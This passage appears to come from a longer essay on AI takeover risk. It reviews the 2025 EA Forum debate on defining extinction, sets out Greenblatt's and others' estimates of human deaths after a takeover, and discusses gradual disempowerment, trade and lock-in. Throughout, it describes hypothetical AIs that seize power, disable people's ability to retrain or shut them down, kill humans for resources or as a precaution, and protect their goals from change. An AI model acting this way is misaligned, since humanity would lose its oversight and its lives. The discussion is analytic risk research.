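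### The 2025 debate week

These differences caused trouble in March 2025 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *Announcing* (2025), Toby Tremlett invited users to spend a week debating whether an extra person or grant would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, because Tremlett thought that most of the value we can expect from the future is probably in worlds where digital minds matter morally and are flourishing.

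Before the week began, the user Ryan Greenblatt listed a range of outcomes, from enlightened human rule to misaligned takeover and worse, and asked which counted as extinction. Tremlett was not sure whether a takeover should count as extinction or just a worse future. Under a note then added to the announcement, it would not count as extinction if happy, conscious AI systems had killed all the humans. Tremlett called this exclusion "a feature not a bug".

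In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), William Kiely complained that the footnote completely changed the meaning of the question, because AI could take over and kill every biological human this century without this counting as extinction, as long as the AI continued to exist. He ignored the footnote and voted for reducing extinction risk.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written with Ord on how to define existential risk, voted for improving the future. Cotton-Barratt thought AI risk deserved the most attention, but nearly all work on it improved futures where "we" survive, even if all humans die. Another user wondered whether Cotton-Barratt had misread the scale. Someone who mainly wanted to stop AI from killing everyone could therefore vote on either side, depending on how they applied the footnote.

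The definition also affected people's estimates. During Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion held on the first day, a user called finm put the chance of extinction this century, as the footnote defined it, at much less than 1%, finding it hard to think of a disaster caused by AI that would leave no survivors, not even AIs. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause in AI development, doubted that AI successors would count as life or matter morally, and put the risk at about 90% without an enforced moratorium.

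Much of this gap is probably a real disagreement about how dangerous AI is. But even if finm had been certain that AI would kill every human, finm could still have answered below 1% under the footnote.

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, suggested asking instead about a point of no return, an event that kills humans and most other mammals and after which no species on Earth ever again develops advanced technology. He put the chance of this happening this century at between 1% and 5%. Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, thought an engineered pandemic might be the main way it could happen. The virus would spare most other animals, but Mogensen doubted that any of them would evolve a culture that builds up technology over generations, as ours does. With the footnote in place, the main threat of extinction might therefore be a virus rather than AI.

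Tremlett's proposed fix was to count AI systems as survivors only if they are morally valuable. Happy machines would still prevent extinction, but a world run by AI systems with no consciousness or moral value would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt replied that this built a judgement about value into the question. That might be acceptable to moral realists, who think there are facts about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Anti-realists deny this, and they might never agree on what counts as extinction.

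Cotton-Barratt also asked what would happen if a small part of an AI system had a little moral value and the rest had none. Suppose nothing in Harbour's galaxy of ports feels anything except one scheduling program, which enjoys its work. Under Tremlett's rule, someone would have to decide how much enjoyment is enough for "us" to have survived.

MacAskill had expected the word "extinction" to confuse the debate, and offered four activities to compare:

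- making sure that Earth-originating intelligent life has a future at all
- making human-controlled futures better
- making AI-controlled futures better
- making human-controlled futures more likely

Cotton-Barratt proposed grouping the first and last of these on one side of the vote and the two kinds of improvement on the other. This would put preventing a takeover on the same side as preventing extinction, where Kiely and many others expected it to be.

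These categories are clearer because they separate who is in control from how well things go, but they don't separate futures in which humanity survives from futures in which it doesn't. The reserve, the comfortable planets and the galaxy of happy machines are all AI-controlled futures. Persuading a future AI ruler to spare humanity and persuading it to make happier machines would both count as making AI-controlled futures better. Someone who cares mostly about keeping people alive would want to split that category by whether humanity survives.

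### When survival is a plain fact

Whether any member of *Homo sapiens* is alive is a question of fact. Whether any human descendants are alive is also mostly a question of fact, though including people whose minds have been copied into computers requires deciding how faithful a copy must be. Whether any Earth-originating intelligent life survives is similarly factual, apart from the dispute over whether a machine is alive. If that life must also be sentient, the facts are much harder to establish, because nobody can directly observe whether a machine feels anything. Even then, two people with completely different values could agree on what they were looking for.

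A definition depends on value judgments if it counts AI systems as survivors only when they have moral value, or only when they have a moral status comparable to ours, as in a definition that Torres quotes from an earlier paper by Greaves and MacAskill. Normative extinction also depends on value judgments, as does every definition based on lost value or expected value. The same is true of potential, if measuring it involves judging how good the possible futures are. Two people could therefore agree about everything the machines do and feel, and still disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had occurred.

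Even a factual definition depends partly on values. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that what we should count as human depends on why we care about human survival. Someone who wants to conserve what already exists will look for beings who resemble us in mind and body. Someone who wants good values to govern the future could accept very strange descendants, as long as they became strange for the right reasons. Mogensen adds that the hard cases are less likely to come up if we ask only about the near future, when the end of humanity and the end of *Homo sapiens* will probably coincide. Limiting the question this way helps less if AI systems could replace us within a few years.

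Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested to Greaves that a purely factual definition of existential catastrophe might have advantages. She is not convinced, and doesn't think either a factual or a value-based definition is clearly better for discussion. People with different values who share a factual definition will agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad those events are, whereas with a value-based definition they will agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify.

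A factual definition seems better for forecasts. If someone gives a 10% chance that every human will be dead by 2100, it is clear what they are predicting, even though nobody could confirm it if it came true. If they give a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, they are combining a prediction about what AI systems will do with a judgement about how good or bad that would be. Someone who made the same prediction but judged the outcome differently could give a very different number.

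## Whether humans would survive a takeover

People who have thought hard about whether any humans would survive an AI takeover disagree widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known pessimists, think everyone would almost certainly die, while William MacAskill thinks humanity would probably survive. Most of their estimates assume that a takeover has happened, so someone could accept those estimates and still think a takeover unlikely.

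### The case that everyone dies

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for a general audience, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They expect such a system to pursue goals unrelated to people, without hating them, and to use the matter and energy that people need to live. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares compared humanity to ants that die when people build a skyscraper.

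In an older post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would have a reason to kill them, because living things contain energy it could use. Citing a half-remembered calculation, Soares says that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as sunlight supplies to a square metre in a day. The Sun can supply vastly more energy, but the AI can use both. Even a slightly faster start has some value to it, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, and probes that leave earlier can get to more of them.

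An AI could also kill people as a side effect of its projects. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze without the AI attacking anybody. MIRI's *The Problem* describes a danger that could come sooner, in which self-replicating machines give off enough heat and waste to make Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Harbour, the port-running AI, could kill people this way just by continuing to build ports, even if it classed no one as a hazard to the timetable.

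Soares's other reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them all closely enough to stop this. According to a class summary from Bucknell University (2026), the book similarly argues that an AI would prefer automated power supplies to ones that people could shut off.

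Some people hope that humans could survive by being useful. Economists have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, a principle called comparative advantage. Yudkowsky (2024) objects in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the textbook arithmetic assumes the weaker party goes on existing. It doesn't show that people could produce more with Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work no longer always paid for their hay, and many were slaughtered for glue.

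There are still plenty of horses because some people like having them around, and Soares agrees that an AI that liked people in this way would keep humans alive. The case for extinction therefore also depends on the AI not caring about people at all, which Soares acknowledges his post does not argue for in depth. He thinks making a superintelligence care even slightly would be almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it good goals. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Because that estimate includes the possibility that no takeover happens, their estimate of the chance of extinction given a takeover must be at least as high.

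### What it would cost to spare people

In a comment on Soares's post, Paul Christiano wrote that he thought a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but he put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. Soares had not asked how much an AI would gain by killing people. Christiano guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could have anyway.

The number is so small because sparing people would mainly just delay the AI. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. An AI that expects to use the resources of many galaxies for billions of years would lose very little by starting a month late, and even less by providing for the people it spared. In a comment on Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), MacAskill estimated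 that the needs of all present civilisation would take about one part in ten trillion of the resources in the solar system alone.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research compares several ways an AI could spare people. Scanning everyone's brain and running the scans as software might take a trillionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people physically alive would take more, and preserving Earth would take more still, though probably less than a billionth. An AI that only slightly wanted humans to survive might therefore boil the oceans and keep everyone in shelters.

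Guarding against a rival AI also seems to require few resources. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter pointed out that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body.

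If sparing people costs this little, the AI needs only a very weak reason to do it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano noted that most societies would spend much more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. Training seems to produce messy preferences, and people are the ones who made the AI and filled its training data. Christiano thought it would be wildly overconfident to rule out that it cared about them a little, one way or the other. (It might also care a little about something that requires them to be dead.)

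An AI could also keep humans alive to trade them to aliens, or to AI systems that aliens built, if it expected to meet any that wanted humanity alive. Acausal trade is a stranger version that requires no meeting. Two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants, because each can work out that the other is reasoning in the same way.

A civilisation that kept control of its AI might simulate many AI systems that wrongly believe they have conquered their makers, and reward the ones that show mercy. A real conqueror that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have some reason to be merciful. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

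Soares has argued against expecting decision theory of this kind to save anyone. He finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he would describe that as everyone dying and kind strangers reviving them. Trade seems to me too speculative to justify much confidence, since nobody knows whether the buyers exist or what they would want.

Greenblatt nevertheless places more of his hope in trade than in the AI's kindness. When a commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* asked for the split, he answered perhaps 60% trade and 40% kindness.

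### Why a little concern might not be enough

An AI could care slightly about people and still devote no resources to them. One commenter on Greenblatt's post observed that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and an AI may prefer that galaxy to eight billion people. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about sunlight. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, and the same share of a $170 billion fortune is about $77. The owner would never miss $77, but still will not give it to everyone who asks.

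Greenblatt replied that an AI with the fruit-buyer's preferences might well let people die, but that caring can also take the form of respect for beings who already exist. He doubted that even fairly utilitarian people would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their planet when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little. Another commenter doubted that humans have this respect, arguing that if conscious aliens had a morality that told them to turn themselves and their children into paperclips, many humans would want to stop them by force, whatever the aliens preferred. This is a fair point about the limits of respect, but wanting to save the aliens' children is weak evidence that someone would kill the aliens for their atoms.

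Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would have to care in exactly the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they imagine an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. On the podcast, Soares gave the example of wolves, which humans liked well enough to breed into dogs. An AI that liked humans might change them just as much. Greenblatt counts a drastic enough forced change to someone's mind as a death. But wolves still exist, and most of these examples threaten people's chances of a good life more than their chances of survival.

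Competition could keep an AI from sparing even a billionth of its resources for humans. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AI systems would gain almost nothing if they all expanded a few days sooner, but one that got a few days ahead of the others might take a much larger share of everything. Suppose three companies have each built a Harbour, and the three systems are racing to cover the planet with ports. Any Harbour that stops to build shelters for people may lose the race. All three could agree to stop and build them, but only if each could trust the others to do it. Soares doubted that there would be long fights over resources, because he expected one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, one of the main reasons to expect extinction becomes weaker.

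Greenblatt mentions two other ways that an AI's slight concern for humans might fail to save them. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay matters a great deal to it. Or it might never get round to saving anyone, much as human organisations rarely do well at tiny tasks that take few resources but are unrelated to their main work.

The argument that sparing people would take few resources also assumes that the AI has already won. Before then, people could launch missiles, sabotage its hardware or build a competing AI. An AI only a little more capable than humanity might decide that the safest plan was to release an engineered virus once it had enough robots to manage without people. One commenter feared that an AI would start a nuclear war by breaking into military software or faking orders. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of the world's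 population.

Greenblatt also took some comfort from how few people coups tend to kill. Several commenters objected that coup leaders need people to govern and foreigners to trade with, while an AI needs neither. Greenblatt accepted that mass killing might help an AI more than it helps coup leaders, but he thought a patient AI could often do better by building up power quietly, since killing large numbers of people would provoke a response. Whether people survive depends largely on how far ahead the AI is when it acts, because an AI that might still lose has a reason to kill them that an overwhelmingly powerful one lacks.

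### How Greenblatt's estimate works

In September 2025, Greenblatt guessed that if AI took over, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction, and that on average about 50% of the people then alive would die. By extinction he meant that the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years. He described his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

He considers three causes of death, starting with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small reason to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because of trade. He then gives a 20% chance that a small reason isn't enough, because of competition, impatience or neglect. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68) that a small reason exists and is enough.

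There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares a lot, which lowers the 20% to about 15%. The risk is also slightly lower because some AI systems may not want to expand quickly at all. Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Expected deaths from this cause are about 30% of humanity: 15 points from extinction, about 7 from cases where many but not all people die, and about 7 from cases with smaller losses.

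The AI might also want to kill people or do something just as bad to them. Humans are everywhere in its training data, so it might pick up an odd goal about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans who happen to be alive. Finally, people could die in the struggle for power itself, including in failed takeover attempts by other AI systems along the way.

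| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| AI wants people dead | 8% | 4% | No figure |
| The struggle for power | No figure | 5%, if expansion does not kill everyone | 25%, if expansion does not kill everyone |
| All causes | No figure | About 25% | About 50% |

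The extinction figures add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. (Treating the causes as independent gives 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter.) In the other 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people die on average. That adds 0.75 × 0.35, or about 26 points, bringing the expected share of people killed to roughly 50%.

Greenblatt doesn't show how he got the 35%, but there is another way to check the total. If 70% of people survive industrial expansion and 75% of those survive the struggle for power, about 53% are left. The chance that the AI wants people dead lowers this by a few points, so the result is again close to half.

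### The guess that matters most

The extinction estimate depends mostly on the 85% chance that the AI has some small reason to spare people. Doubling the chance that the struggle for power kills everyone would raise the estimate by only about 5 percentage points, and doubling the figure for an AI that wants people dead would add about 4.

A reader who commented on Redwood Research's copy of the post found the reasoning sensible but would lower the 85% to 10–15% at most. The reader assigned 1% to the AI's own preferences, 1% to acausal trade with humans in other branches of the universe who had solved alignment, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. Replacing 85% with 12% lowers the chance that a small reason exists and suffices from about 70% to about 10%. Industrial expansion would then kill most people in almost nine out of ten takeovers, and expected deaths from all causes would be around 90%.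 Changing this one guess removes most of the difference between Greenblatt's view and that of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Greenblatt later moved partly in the same direction. In the comments on his notes, he gave about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough on its own to use one ten-billionth of its resources to keep people alive. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, almost exactly his original figure. But he agreed that they are correlated, and someone who gives no weight to trade would be left with a 35% chance.

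In the same comment he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and the chance that it causes something close to extinction to perhaps 25%. If the other causes stay the same, the total chance of extinction rises to about a third. He had once started from a third, in a comment on Soares's post, but then decided that even the chance of more than 99% of people dying was closer to 20%. He made these changes after thinking more about the same arguments, which gives some idea of how uncertain his estimates are.

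### Other estimates

John Clark Levin, writing in 2026, thought Greenblatt put too much weight on outcomes in which a middling share of people die. He argued that if the oceans began to boil, people would fight back desperately, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. Levin compared this to plane crashes, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubted that a rogue AI would calmly weigh people's lives against distant galaxies, since current models that defy people often seem to have slipped into an irrational or malicious persona.

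Levin gave a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number alive in something like a zoo. Levin put expected deaths given a takeover at about 89% of people. That figure follows if a takeover means only the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die. The near-total deaths contribute 29 points and the middle group contributes about 4, and 33 divided by 37 is about 89%.

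This apparently leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody, which makes the result much higher. If such takeovers made up 29 of the remaining 63 points, the same judgements would give 33 divided by 66, or 50%, which is Greenblatt's figure.

Linch, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, also found intermediate death tolls implausible, and expected a takeover to kill either less than 5% of people or more than 95%. This is compatible with an average of 50%, because an even chance of killing everyone or no one has the same average as a certainty of killing half, although the chance of extinction is 50% in the first case and zero in the second.

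MacAskill, in the same discussion, thought it more than 50% likely, and maybe 80% or more, that the human species would continue past 2100 if humanity lost power. In his view, only a tiny fraction of AI systems would need to care a tiny amount about keeping people around. They might do so out of nostalgia, to honour promises made on the way to power, or to run experiments on them. Greenblatt gives the species a similar chance of surviving, about 75%, although his expected death toll is 50% of humanity. Both survival estimates would include a takeover that killed seven billion people. MacAskill's estimate also covers a wider range of events, since he thinks people would feel fairly comfortable with most of the ways they might lose power.

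| Who | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Over 90% chance of extinction | No aggressive policy response soon |
| Christiano | Around 50% chance of billions of deaths | AI takeover |
| Greenblatt, September 2025 | About 25% chance of extinction, 50% expected deaths | AI takeover |
| Levin | About 89% expected deaths | AI takeover, apparently only if over 1% of people die |
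| Linch | Under 5% or over 95% of people die | AI takeover |
| MacAskill | Over 50%, maybe 80%, chance that the species continues past 2100 | Humanity loses power, perhaps willingly |

Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, estimated the risks from precedents such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how the precedents are combined, the average chance was about 0.03–4% that AI causes human extinction by 2070 and about 16–26% that AI controls the resources humans now hold, making control at least four times as likely as extinction. None of the precedents involves anything much more capable than people in every way, so they can't show what a superintelligence would do, but they give some support to treating loss of control and extinction as separate events.

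### What evidence could help

All of these estimates are judgements, because nobody has observed a takeover. One commenter on Greenblatt's post wondered whether people know enough to give a numerical estimate. Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about the answer should change what anyone does.

Further research could make some of the inputs more certain. Engineers could study how quickly self-copying factories would heat the planet and how long it would take to move everyone into shelters, which would test the claim that sparing people would cause a delay of about a month. Researchers could also test whether AI models will give up part of a goal to spare beings who can do nothing in return, and whether they still do so as the sacrifice grows. A model that spares them only when the sacrifice is small is behaving like the fruit-buyer.

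Good results from current models would be only limited reassurance, because a takeover would be a sign that training had gone wrong. The reader who gave 10–15% argued that if developers could make an AI care about people properly, there would probably be no takeover. Greenblatt thinks an AI could come to care slightly about people even if its developers lacked that much skill. Tests on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have bad goals would be more relevant, since they could show whether any concern for people remains when the rest of the training fails.

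Other evidence will become available only as AI develops, including whether several systems of similar strength are competing or one is far ahead. Competition would raise the danger from races and preemptive killing, while a large lead would make the outcome depend more on what the leading system cares about. People can also affect the number of deaths directly. Greenblatt points out that measures that would not prevent a takeover in the long run could still save lives in failed attempts before then. Better defences against engineered pandemics would be one example.

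## Humans who survive without control

Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover is about three times as likely to leave some people alive as to kill everyone. The survivors would lose control of the future but might lose little else. Whether their world would be a dystopia depends partly on how they live and partly on how much control matters for its own sake.

### Power over people and power to do things

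Bales distinguishes two senses of power. One agent has power over another if it can get the other to do things it otherwise wouldn't. An agent has power to do things if a wide range of actions is open to it. Bales is most interested in people's power to build a good life, for which they need food, shelter, company and something worth doing.

A gain in power to do things need not come at anyone's expense. If a researcher cures a cancer, the researcher gets rich and the patients get well, so all of them can do more than before. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power of this kind. Bales therefore thinks it takes a further argument to show that people would lose power if AI systems gained it. He describes three ways this could happen:

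- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation: people lose the power to build good lives.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

People could lose power over AI systems and still gain power to do things. Suppose Harbour, the port-running AI, ends people's ability to retrain AI systems or switch them off, and then leaves Earth alone. Its ships make goods so cheap that ordinary families can afford medicine and travel that only billionaires could afford before. Yet no parliament can close a port, and nobody on Earth has any say in what Harbour builds on other planets. In a similar case from Bales, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way for a civilisation of their own. He leaves somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, because he thinks that depends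 partly on how undesirable it would be.

How much people lose also depends on the AI systems' goals. An AI that aims only to give advice on one share trade within the next minute would gain little from controlling civilisation as a whole, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, might treat even slight human interference as a threat.

An AI system's strength also affects whether it has a reason to control people. It has one only if it is strong enough to do so but still weak enough to need human labour or fear human resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone. A system might dominate people while it is in this zone, then stop controlling them once it grows stronger. But an AI that no longer needs people also has one less reason to avoid harming them.

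### Four lives under AI rule

A dystopia is a lasting bad state of the world in which people are still alive. The word fits some kinds of AI rule much better than others.

In one scenario, a few million people live under guard on a reserve while unfeeling machinery fills the galaxy. Soares expects something like this at best. In a response copied into the discussion of *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*, he writes that a rogue superintelligence would reduce humanity to "something like zoo animals".

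Life in the reserve might still be very comfortable. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers benefit from using them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for people. It would keep them only if it cared about them slightly, and it could then look after them as well as their small share of resources allowed. One commenter replied that people wouldn't choose what they were given, and that they might get only storage space for their brain scans.

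Even in a comfortable reserve, the guards dominate the inhabitants, and anyone who wants to leave may find life there terrible. On the impartial view, though, nearly all of the loss is outside the reserve. "Dystopia" is an odd name for that loss, because nobody is there to have a bad life.

Humans might instead live without confinement, with thousands of planets and every comfort. They elect mayors and run football leagues, while AI systems decide everything else. Most people alive today have almost no individual influence over civilisation, and few of them think this makes their lives dystopian. However, voters today can join together to persuade politicians, who are people with similar needs. Humans in this scenario have no such way to influence the AI systems.

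The dependants' descendants would also be limited in what they could become. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that thinking takes matter, so people with a tiny share of it could never grow into minds that rival their rulers'. Someone who cares only about welfare might see this as a good life despite the limit, but someone who agrees with Jaspers about freedom would call it a dystopia, however happy the dependants were.

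In another version of AI rule, the AI rewires everyone's brain so that they strongly approve of it. Greenblatt, who gives this example, counts these people as dead. In a footnote to his estimates, he defines death to include some changes made to a person without their informed consent. A change counts if the person would consider it about as bad as dying, or if it turns them into an extremely different person, for example by giving them wildly different preferences. Copying someone's brain into a computer without consent also counts, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. Since Greenblatt defines extinction as the death of everyone, humanity could be extinct by his definition while eight billion people are still physically alive.

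There is a good reason to define death this way. If you learned that someone would replace everything you care about tomorrow with devotion to a port authority, you might take little comfort in knowing that your heart would keep beating. But Greenblatt's rule depends on consent, and death normally doesn't. A person who agrees to be shot still dies, but under the rule a person who knowingly chooses the rewiring survives it. The rule therefore seems to track whether something as bad as death has happened to people, rather than whether they still exist.

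Greenblatt's rule makes survival depend partly on values. Normally an observer could find out whether humanity had survived by looking for living humans. Under this rule, the observer would also need to know what those humans used to care about, and how much change counts as death. Children born after the rewiring complicate this further. They might grow up approving of the AI without anyone having altered them, so the rule apparently counts them as alive, even if they think exactly as their "dead" parents do.

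This probably makes little difference to Greenblatt's numbers. He gives only a 4% chance that everyone dies because the AI wants to kill people or do something equivalent to killing them. If that 4% includes all the rewiring, leaving it out would lower his 25% estimate of extinction by at most four percentage points. For sorting outcomes, though, it seems clearer to say that the altered people are alive and that something about as bad as death has happened to them. Their world then counts as a dystopia even though none of them would see it that way.

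An AI might also rule people as a parent does. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, proposed that developers try to give AI systems something like maternal instincts. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. But that control is limited, since a baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, while she decides where the family lives.

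Having power over someone doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains, but with the players' consent and for their good. A caring AI would share the coach's good motives but might not have people's consent. Bales also discusses a stricter idea, which he traces to the philosopher Philip Pettit, that one agent can dominate another by being able to control them, even if it never does. By that standard, even a loving AI might dominate people.

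Good parents also try to raise children who can manage without them. An AI that did the same would eventually hand decisions back to people or share them, and its rule would have been a guardianship. If it kept humanity in the nursery for billions of years, people would live much like the comfortable dependants. They would probably be safer, because an AI that loved them would go on looking after them when it became expensive. (If its developers had meant it to rule, it would not be misaligned, so this would be disempowerment without a misaligned AI takeover.)

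### How institutions could stop needing people

People could end up in some of these situations without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how ordinary competition could take control away from humanity, even if each AI system did the task it was given. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they cannot run without people. Votes and consumer choices give people some influence, but much of it comes from others needing their work and cooperation.

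In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70%. You can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want your money, and you have money because somebody wants your work. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, a firm that insists on human workers and managers will lose out to one that doesn't. People then lose their wages, and firms have less reason to make things that people want.

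Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue, known as rentier states, need their citizens less. They can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing everyone else, and they tend to be less responsive to the public. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but AI-run security forces might never refuse. Dockworkers could once force a government to negotiate by striking, but they lose that leverage if Harbour runs the docks.

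The danger for culture is that ideas can spread without people. In the past, an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems also write, read and pass on ideas, a harmful ideology can outlast the people it harms. Human culture might flourish and still be marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have little influence within the states around them even though their artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work than ever.

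People may not be able to use one institution to repair another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would replace the lost wages, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

Losing control could leave people comfortable or kill them. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of it falls from 100% to 1%. They are ten times richer, but 99% of the economy serves other purposes. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently rich economy. If AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until food costs a hundred times as much, a tenfold rise in income won't buy enough to eat.

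The argument depends on people letting this continue for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans lose power. People who are losing their jobs but can still vote might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be hard, because a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. The comparison with oil states is suggestive but far from conclusive. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still needs its citizens for nearly everything except the oil money.

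### Whether trade would protect people

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has argued that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be a good thing from an impartial point of view. Aristocrats lost much of their relative power in the industrial revolution, but many went on living well because the whole economy grew, and most other people gained. Barnett thinks humans could similarly own land, businesses and investments in an economy run mostly by AI, and live off them as retirees do today. The AI systems might be moral patients too, in which case their gains would also count. Greenblatt would not call this a takeover, because his definition excludes power that AI systems gain by making deals with people and largely honoring those deals.

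One person who replied to Barnett asked what humans would have to sell if machines were better at nearly everything. Another asked whether AI systems wouldn't earn higher returns on their capital and end up owning all of it. Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth and reinvest everything at 5% a year, while AI systems earn 10%. The AI systems catch up after about a century, and after two centuries people own less than 1%. But by then people are also about 17,000 times richer than when they started. On these made-up numbers Barnett is right about living standards, and his critics are right that people lose almost all their influence. (People could narrow the gap by paying AI systems to invest for them.)

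All of this depends on the law continuing to protect human property. Barnett points out that the law already protects individuals who are far weaker than the rest of society. But the rest of society consists of other weak individuals who want the same protection. AI systems might enforce property rights among themselves without extending them to humans. One critic asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. The history of aristocrats is mixed. Many British peers kept their estates, while Russian nobles lost theirs after 1917 and some were killed.

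Bales suggests that AI systems might prefer trade to force because attacking people would be risky. People would probably fight back, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. But he notes that critics accuse powerful countries of using trade and loans to control weaker ones, and AI systems could do the same to people. The risk of retaliation also shrinks as AI systems grow stronger. Trade seems most likely to protect people while they still have something to sell or some ability to fight, but the hope Barnett describes requires the law to remain in force after they have neither.

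### Why AI rule might never end

Losing control would be a much smaller disaster if people could expect to regain it after a century or two. Lock-in happens when some feature of the future, such as who rules, becomes very unlikely to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use the term in roughly this way in *AGI and Lock-in*, and argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values exactly and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions or even trillions of years.

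No emperor has ever kept control permanently. Rulers die, and Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* suggests several other reasons: each generation replaces the last, governments can't watch everyone, and droughts or shortages upset their plans. Karnofsky mostly discusses digital people, meaning human minds that run as software, but he thinks misaligned AI could remove these obstacles too.

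An AI system can protect its goals from accidental change by storing several copies and comparing them. Suppose it keeps three copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted in a given year, and repairs any copy that disagrees with the other two. If the failures are independent, the chance that two copies fail in the same year is about three in a trillion, and more copies would make it smaller. Karnofsky adds that a society that stays open to change has a new chance to choose lock-in every year, and may never get out once it does.

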